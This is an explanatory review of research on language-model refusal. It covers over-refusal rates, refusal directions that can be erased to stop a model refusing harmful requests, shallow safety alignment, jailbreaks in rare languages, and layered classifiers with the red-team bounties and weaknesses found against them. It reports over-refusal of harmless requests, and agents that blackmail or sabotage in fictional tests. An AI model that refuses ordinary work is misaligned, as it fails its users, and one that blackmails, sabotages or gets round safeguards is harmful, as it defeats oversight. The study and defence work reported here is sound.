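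The comparison also overstates the benefit of matched examples, because no developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the model with generic examples refused none of the mathematics problems and only 6.7% of everyday requests, against 4.4% with matched examples. The difference remained large on the OR-Bench hard set, where the model refused 98.5% of prompts with generic examples and 57.1% with matched ones. Matched examples may therefore matter most for borderline prompts.

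The matched examples also made the model less safe. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that Llama 3 answered rose from 1.4% with generic examples to 8.0% with matched ones. With reinforcement learning, it rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. When the harmless examples were less similar to the harmful prompts, the model answered only about 4% of the harmful prompts but refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests. A harmless example that differs from a harmful one by a single phrase teaches the model to distinguish the two, but it also seems to make the model slightly more likely to answer the harmful version.

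All these rates are approximate because Xue and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword filter that looked for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues tried a similar filter on XSTest, it classed GPT-4's condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal. The filter put GPT-4's refusal rate on the harmless questions at 13.2%, but when the researchers read the responses themselves, they counted 8.4% as full or partial refusals. An error of that size wouldn't change the main pattern, but it could matter for the smaller differences.

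### Why wording matters more for some prompts than others

Other evidence suggests that refusal depends on meaning. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used the two-factor design and found that a small Qwen model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. Among harmless prompts, it refused 59% of those that sounded alarming and 8% of those that did not.

This is compatible with the large word effects that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the two experiments used different kinds of prompt. Suppose that a model's chance of refusing is σ(z), where z adds up all the evidence for refusal and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, as in a reward model. Suppose also that one alarming word adds 1.5 to z. The effect on the refusal rate then depends on where the prompt started:

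| Refusal rate without the word | Refusal rate with the word | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 99% | 99.8% | less than 1 point |

The word has the same effect on z in every row, but it changes many decisions only where the model was undecided. Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for such prompts. They added words to harmful prompts that a model sometimes answered and replaced words in harmless prompts that it wrongly refused. Their figures of 10 to 49 points and 3 to 28 points therefore describe borderline cases, and the average effect across all chatbot requests would be smaller. The most extreme words, however, also caused many refusals of requests that the model had almost never refused before.

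Zhang and colleagues' own data show that context matters too. They had built their direction from alarming words, yet it separated XSTest's harmful questions from its harmless ones, even though both kinds often contain the word "kill". When one question of each kind was picked at random, the harmful one was further along the direction at least 94% of the time in every model.

The experiments suggest that refusal in these models depends on harm in most clear cases and on wording in many unclear ones, so neither meaning nor wording alone explains it. The results on refusal triggers suggest that some of this apparent sensitivity to wording may be sensitivity to a subject. A model trained on data that mentions office documents only in requests for help with theft could refuse a harmless question about them in almost any wording.

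How far this applies to the largest models is uncertain. The models in these experiments had 27 billion weights at most, and Zhang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the five Qwen3.5 models, so those models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning might reduce the effect of a single word, much as the draft plan in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* gave the model more information to use than the word "kill". Larger size alone doesn't seem to reduce the effect, since within the Qwen3.5 family an added word had an effect of 10 points in the smallest model and 49 in the largest.

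Anthropic's very low refusal rates on harmless requests suggest that its models have fewer borderline cases, or at least that its tests contain few. Wording could still strongly affect the cases that remain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tests with added words and synonyms need only a model's replies, so outsiders could run them on closed models too.

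## Whether a model that recognises harm refuses

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, as a keyword filter misses a misspelt word, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Neither the reply nor a count of refusals shows which failure occurred, so researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations.

### How probes and directions work

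To find a harm signal, researchers run a set H of harmful prompts and a set N of harmless ones through the model, and treat the activations for each prompt as a point in space. They then subtract the average point for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones:

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over harmful prompts − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over harmless prompts

h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and |H| and |N| are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. The vector r, called the "difference of means", points from the mean activation for harmless prompts to the mean activation for harmful ones. Dividing r by its length gives a direction u, and the score of prompt x along u is h(x) · u.

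Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts are at (3, 6) and (5, 4), with an average of (4, 5), and two harmless ones are at (0, 2) and (2, 0), with an average of (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompts score 6.6 and 6.2, and the harmless ones score 1.6 and 1.2. A simple probe compares this score with a threshold, such as the midpoint of 3.9. It would narrowly classify a new prompt at (4, 2), which scores 4.0, as harmful.

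A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations, as Zhang and colleagues did with their word direction. In the example, adding r to the harmless prompt at (0, 2) moves it to (3, 6), where one of the harmful prompts was. If the model now refuses the harmless prompt, the direction can cause refusal. Researchers can also erase the score along a direction and see what the model stops doing.

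### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 openly downloadable chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and for each model kept the one that most affected refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

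The result suggested that a single direction controls refusal, but it didn't show what triggers refusal. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction separating the two sets could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

Later work also found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that there are families of directions, each of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. All of them reliably produced refusals, but the style of the refusal depended on the direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found more independence between categories in a Gemma model, where switching off the features linked to one category mainly reduced refusals in that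 category. This fits the earlier experiment in which García-Ferrero and colleagues removed a Qwen model's political refusals and kept its safety refusals.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, broke refusal down further with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used 861 harmful prompts to search for small sets of features that refusal depended on, and found 110 in a Llama model and 2,538 in a smaller Gemma model. Switching off random features had almost no effect on refusal.

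Some of these features concerned harm or violence, but most seemed from their descriptions to concern programming or punctuation. A language model wrote those descriptions after looking at sample texts, and they may not be reliable enough to show that refusal depends on superficial cues. When three people judged which kinds of harm a feature related to, their answers matched the feature's measured activity only 13% of the time.

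The evidence for redundancy is better. Of the 110 Llama features, 77 were inactive on these prompts, yet refusal still depended on them because some became active when the researchers switched other features off. A single direction may therefore summarise a mechanism with many parts, including backups. Prakash and colleagues studied only two models and note that two autoencoders trained on the same data may share only about 30% of their features.

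### Separate signals for harm and refusal

An experiment has to include the model's mistakes to separate harm from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these prompts with those for harmful prompts it refused and harmless prompts it answered, to see which were closer. They made the comparison at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after some formatting markers.

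| Type of mistake | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt that the model answered | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless prompt that the model refused | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and just before the reply they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. This pattern held on average in two Llama models and a Qwen model. According to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, though, the activations just before the reply might still represent harm, if the model had misjudged the harm by then.

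The researchers therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing require opposite answers. They gave the model a user's request, such as to make a cake, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Without intervention, the model answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

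The result for the harm direction is strong because a direction that only produced refusals would have made "Certainly" less likely. The result for the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a typical word of refusal, so the answer would probably have stayed the same even if the model's judgement had changed. Zhao and colleagues also tried a request about a bomb, where the correct answer was "Certainly", and the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". This direction therefore seems mainly to produce words of refusal, whatever the question.

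In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding the harm direction still caused refusals, so the two are connected. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harm signal.

This suggests using the harm signal as a check on the model. On one group of jailbreak prompts, a detector based on Qwen2's harm signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. Zhao and colleagues describe their detector as competitive overall and single out this group as one where it did particularly well.

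*HARC* (2026) found that a Llama model's signals for recognising harm and for refusing were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers. It proposes training that links the two.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated what information refusal uses, mainly through experiments on OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions saved throughout its training. OLMo-3 could distinguish moral from neutral content early in its initial training on text, and later safety training did little to change this ability. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the model before safety training.

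Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the requests in each pair. Swapping more of the model's moral information changed its moral judgements more, but its refusals responded to little beyond one signal for harm. OLMo-3's refusals therefore use something closer to meaning than a word list is, but much narrower than the information it uses to judge right and wrong. This may not hold for other models, since a Llama model's refusals drew on broader moral information and the result for a Qwen model was unclear.

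### Whether the harm signal is a word signal

These studies assume that the apparent harm signal actually tracks harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harm mostly pick up phrasing and alarming words. They trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right over 98% of the time on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets.

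The researchers next had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless without changing their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% correctly. They also mislabelled 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest as harmful.

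This is convincing evidence about these probes but less convincing about the models. The harmful and harmless training prompts differed in phrasing as well as harm, and a probe, like a toxicity classifier, uses whatever separates its examples. A probe can also rank prompts correctly but misclassify them. If every prompt in a new dataset scores a little lower, the harmful ones may all fall below the probe's threshold even though they still score above comparable harmless ones. The direction that Zhang and colleagues built from words separated XSTest's harmful questions from its harmless ones, so some models contain a better signal than these probes used.

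### Recognition without refusal in less common languages

Translation is a demanding test of wording because it changes every word. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three open models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of a large web archive, a rough guide to how much of each language the models had seen in training.

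| Model | Harmful prompts refused in 10 common languages | Harmful prompts refused in 6 rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

To test whether the models refused less in rare languages because they understood them too poorly to recognise harm, the researchers computed a harm direction from the common languages only and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in some where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

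However, harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages. Suppose that in English, harmful prompts score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the same prompts score 4 and 0 in another language, the model still separates them clearly but answers both. Adding more of the harm direction restored many refusals, which supports this account.

A keyword filter can't fail in this way, because it detects nothing when a translated request contains none of the words on its list. Somebody has to add the new words. A model with a working harm signal may only need a different threshold. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each rare language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then used it to decide whether to strengthen or remove the harm signal while the model replied. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose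 from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The model still answered some harmful prompts after the researchers had strengthened the signal, so the threshold was not the only problem.

The experiment also answers part of the objection from Wang and colleagues. A direction that works in a language and script it was not computed from can't depend on particular spellings, but it could still depend on subject matter. If the model represents the Khmer word for "bomb" much as it represents the English one, a signal for alarming subjects would transfer just as well as a signal for harm. Testing the direction on translations of harmless questions that sound alarming would help to distinguish the two signals.

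*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a model tested on English and several Indian languages. In the middle layers, where the harm signal was strongest, a probe could identify a prompt's language only 40% of the time, against 99.6% in the first layer. The changes that produced a refusal came in much later layers, in a direction almost unrelated to the harm signal. A model could therefore detect harm similarly well across languages and still refuse unevenly. None of the models Aziz and colleagues tested had more than nine billion weights, and the largest commercial systems may have a much smaller language gap.

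### Safety training in the first words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the version of Llama 2 that had received no safety training start its replies with a refusal phrase was enough to cut its rate of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

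They also compared the predictions of the trained and untrained models at each token of a harmful reply. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The reason follows from how a model assigns a probability to a whole reply:

p(harmful reply | prompt) = p(first token | prompt) × p(the rest | prompt, first token)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But once the first token is in place, the harmful continuation still has a probability of 0.9. Ordinary training does little to lower this second probability. People don't write example replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse, and reinforcement learning almost never penalises a model that always starts with a refusal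 for what it would have written after a different start.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on replies of exactly that unnatural kind. They took 256 harmful prompts and minimised

α × [−log p(refusal | prompt, first k tokens of a harmful reply)] + (1 − α) × [−log p(usual answer | harmless prompt)]

with α at 0.2. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts as they were. When the opening of a harmful reply was already in place, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained one in 3% to 5%.

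After retraining, the model did almost as well on general instructions, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because general instructions seldom sound alarming. The retraining gave only limited protection against someone deliberately training the model to be harmful.

More recent work suggests that standard methods still suppress unsafe text too weakly further into a reply, but that developers can improve this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as much as ordinary direct preference optimisation did, averaged over three models.

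A model's recognition of harm also seems to outlast its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of harmful replies and read the activations there. The harm signal at the marker became clearer as the reply got longer, and it was much clearer than at the surrounding words.

However, depth and sensitivity to wording are separate problems. Even if a model can stop halfway through a harmful reply, its recognition of harm may still depend on a few alarming words.

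### Reasoning about a written policy

In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy, that has its own policy. A reasoning model receives the prompt with the policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune a model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. They then train the model further with reinforcement learning.

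Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this by training six small open models, with up to 14 billion weights, on reasoning from seven teacher models. The trained models learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave harmful answers, even when their reasoning looked sound. When the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt, many prompts that had produced a harmful reply on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time.

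The unsafe replies tended to have activations close to those of the student before its safety training, which suggests that the training had not removed the old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from the eight replies, the one whose activations were least like those of the original model. On three sets of jailbreak prompts, this reduced harmful replies by 28% to 35% on average. Scores fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test, though they call the loss of usefulness minimal. They did not measure over-refusal.

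These students copied another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI could train a strong reasoning model on its own, so the results may understate what the method can do. But reasoning doesn't seem to remove the effect of wording in stronger models either. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two requests for the same technical details about fireworks, one blunter than the other. o3 answered one, which its written reasoning treated as an engineering problem, and refused the other, which it treated as a request for help with an explosive device. Reblitz-Richardson also found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, registered harm, but its reasoning could lead it to either refuse or comply.

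### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues blame the inconsistency in o3 on training that makes the model guess a user's intent from the prompt and then either comply or refuse. Their alternative, safe completions, went into GPT-5. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a reply is

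reward = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general safety explanation has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation. A borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 would earn 0.45.

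To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts, mainly about illegal activity:

| | Replies rated safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
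|---|---|---|
| Matched model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In automatic grading of replies to about 9,000 prompts, the model in the matched pair trained with safe completions gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe replies when it was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. GPT-5's replies were safer than o3's by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

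The change in over-refusal is harder to judge, because the study rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 instead of counting wrongful refusals. A bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal that offers concrete alternatives can score 3. The largest gain in the matched pair, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts. The model should withhold the answer to those anyway, so the gain mostly reflects better refusals. The gain on harmless prompts was small.

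In principle, this training should make wording matter less. Two requests for the same dangerous details have the same unsafe answer, so the model is not rewarded for giving it to either one. GPT-5 withheld the technical details that o3 had supplied and offered general safety guidance. But under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse someone who states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so some sensitivity to wording is deliberate. The published comparisons sort prompts by intent and subject, so they don't measure the effects of unfamiliar wording or of the prompt's language.

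The method also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model can't know what a user intends, because a model can often tell whether an answer contains dangerous instructions without knowing who wants them. But this doesn't help with their example of a phishing email.

### Training on principles and reasons

Anthropic has tried teaching models why they should behave in a certain way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude as an agent in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they started from, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

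The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved the same way in the new examples but now gave reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

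A third set of examples worked just as well with far less data, although it looked quite different from the test. In each example, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The most important step was having Claude revise each answer against the relevant part of the constitution; without it, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The model is very unlikely to have succeeded by recognising familiar wording or situations, because it had only given advice in training and had to act on its own in the test.

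By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The narrow training fixed the cases it covered, much as a new SpamAssassin rule did.

A related experiment shows why reasons might matter. Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences by different values, then on identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the value from its documents to new subjects such as art and transport. The examples alone were consistent with either value, much as refusals can be consistent with a rule about words or a rule about meaning, and the documents determined which value each model learned. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*,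 models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour. The researchers had not tested whether the effect survives heavy reinforcement learning.

Blackmail by an agent is a different failure from answering a harmful question, so these figures can't show how much such training changes harmful compliance or over-refusal. To find out, a developer could train one model on refusals that give reasons and another on the same refusals without the reasons, then test both on requests in which harm, wording and language are varied separately.

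## Classifiers, monitoring and access limits around deployed models

Models that reason about a written policy or are trained on principles still comply with some harmful requests. Companies that sell access to their most capable models therefore add separate checks outside the models, so a dangerous answer reaches a user only if several checks fail. Email providers did something similar when they began scoring senders as well as messages.

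### The checks in order

A request first goes to an input classifier, which can block it before the model replies. If the request passes, the model may still refuse. While the model writes, an output classifier scans the reply and can cut it off. Afterwards the company can review what an account has asked for over days or weeks, and close the account. It can also reserve its most capable systems for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

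Adding checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the input classifier, the model and the output classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

but if all three miss the same requests, it stays at 10%. Wrong blocks also add up. If each check stops a different 1% of harmless requests, users lose 3% of them, so a company that adds checks needs each one to be more accurate on harmless requests.

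Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested known jailbreaks against models with input and output filters. They found that nearly all of the jailbreaks could be detected by at least one filter, though the filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

Tests of a model alone can therefore exaggerate the danger from the finished product. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker published what looked like sensitive answers from it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the product's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. That definition benefits the company, but it is reasonable if the separate classifiers were still working.

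### Training a classifier from written rules

The best-documented classifiers of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a list of the kinds of content to allow and block, which they call a constitution. This list is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones.

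A language model without safety training writes requests that fit each item on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks without changing their meaning. Another program generates further attacks. The researchers add many ordinary, harmless requests and fine-tune two language models on the combined data, one to check inputs and one to check outputs.

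This should make the classifiers less dependent on wording, because each harmful request appears in their training data in many languages and phrasings, always with the same label. In the researchers' tests, classifiers trained on more kinds of rewriting generally caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed items on the list essential for limiting over-refusal. These items serve the same purpose as the harmless sentences containing "gay" that Dixon and colleagues added to their training data.

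The output classifier can't wait for the end of a reply, since users see the text as the model writes it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

λ × L_text + Σₜ L_harm(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and L_harm penalises estimates far from y. L_text keeps the classifier able to predict ordinary text, and λ sets its weight. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high estimate ends the reply for good.

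Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its safeguards, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that worked on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, the most successful participant got six answers, even with all of that participant's methods combined.

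The researchers care about universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Sharma and colleagues use a version of the calculation that is more generous to the attacker, who gets partial information when they don't get a full answer. They still find a large reduction in risk for long processes. They describe the calculation as an illustration, and it leaves out the possibility that someone who fails at one step may find the answer in a textbook.

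The early version was useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. For an improved version aimed at chemical weapons, the researchers used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed content:

| | Claude with safety training only | Claude with the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
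| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost | – | 23.7% more |

The 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different systems, though people often quote them together. Human attackers spent the 3,000 hours on a version that refused almost half of all traffic. The 0.38 points come from the improved version, which was tested only against a fixed set of attempts. Jian and colleagues' work on content moderators shows how much better attackers do when they can revise their attempts. The 0.38 points amount to 19 conversations, and the increase was larger among chemistry questions.

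Sharma and colleagues also measured what each check contributed, using a sample of the human attackers' prompts. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had often changed what their questions asked to get them through. Refusal training helped little on these prompts, but it would do far better against blunt requests, because the attackers wrote these prompts specifically to beat a safety-trained model.

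### Reading the request and the reply together

A harmful exchange can look harmless to a classifier that sees only the request or only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers had exploited this weakness in Anthropic's earlier design, and responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the request.

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some computing time but do not lead directly to refusals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that only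 determines whether the subject is biology. That test would be a terrible rule for refusals, but it works well enough for choosing which exchanges to examine more closely.

In Anthropic's final design, the cheap check is a probe on the activations of the model it guards. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it posed a problem, because each label applied to a whole exchange and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t in the text the weight

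wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions score −2, 0 and 4, their weights are 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore pays almost no penalty for giving the innocent opening a low score. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight and a heavy penalty.

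If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On stored jailbreaks, a probe and a classifier together did better than either alone or two classifiers together. The scores of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, which suggests that the probe and classifier made more independent mistakes.

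Paid attackers tested each design with eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
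| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large and hard to dispute, but the security gain is less certain because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If discoveries were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be 12% even with no improvement. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through. No paid attacker found a method that got answers to all eight questions against either of the last two designs, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers run in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

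Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. But their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the difference did not come from the new architecture. A low rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate in a small group of conversations. If one conversation in 500 were about microbiology and every refusal fell on those conversations, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing a quarter of them.

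### Updating a classifier after an attack

SpamAssassin's maintainers took from several months to more than two years to produce each release that Guerra and colleagues tested. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how much a company could improve its defence after seeing one example of a new attack. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model generate about 1,000 imitations of the example with different harmful requests, then used these to update the defence.

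One study compared five ways of updating a defence. In one, a language model wrote text patterns much like SpamAssassin's rules. Another fine-tuned a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on imitations of the attacks. After one example of each attack, both cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. Against variants that neither defence had seen, the patterns lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned model did.

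Fine-tuning the guard reduced success by 99.6% for the original attacks and 93.6% for the variants. An attack that used to work half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time as a variant. The guard refused hardly any more harmless questions than before, but the researchers had trained it on harmless questions from the same collection they used for testing, so this result may understate how often it would refuse other harmless questions.

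The researchers also wrote the variants in advance. A real attacker would test the updated guard and adapt to it. The automated rewriter did this in Jian and colleagues' experiment, where fine-tuning on past evasion helped very little. The method also depends on the company noticing a successful attack, by reviewing conversations afterwards or paying outsiders to look for attacks.

Anthropic had to make such an update under pressure in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of a model as capable as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government learned of this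 and restricted exports of the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned on 1 July. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests the original leak did little harm. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it corresponds to Peng and colleagues' easier test and doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants.

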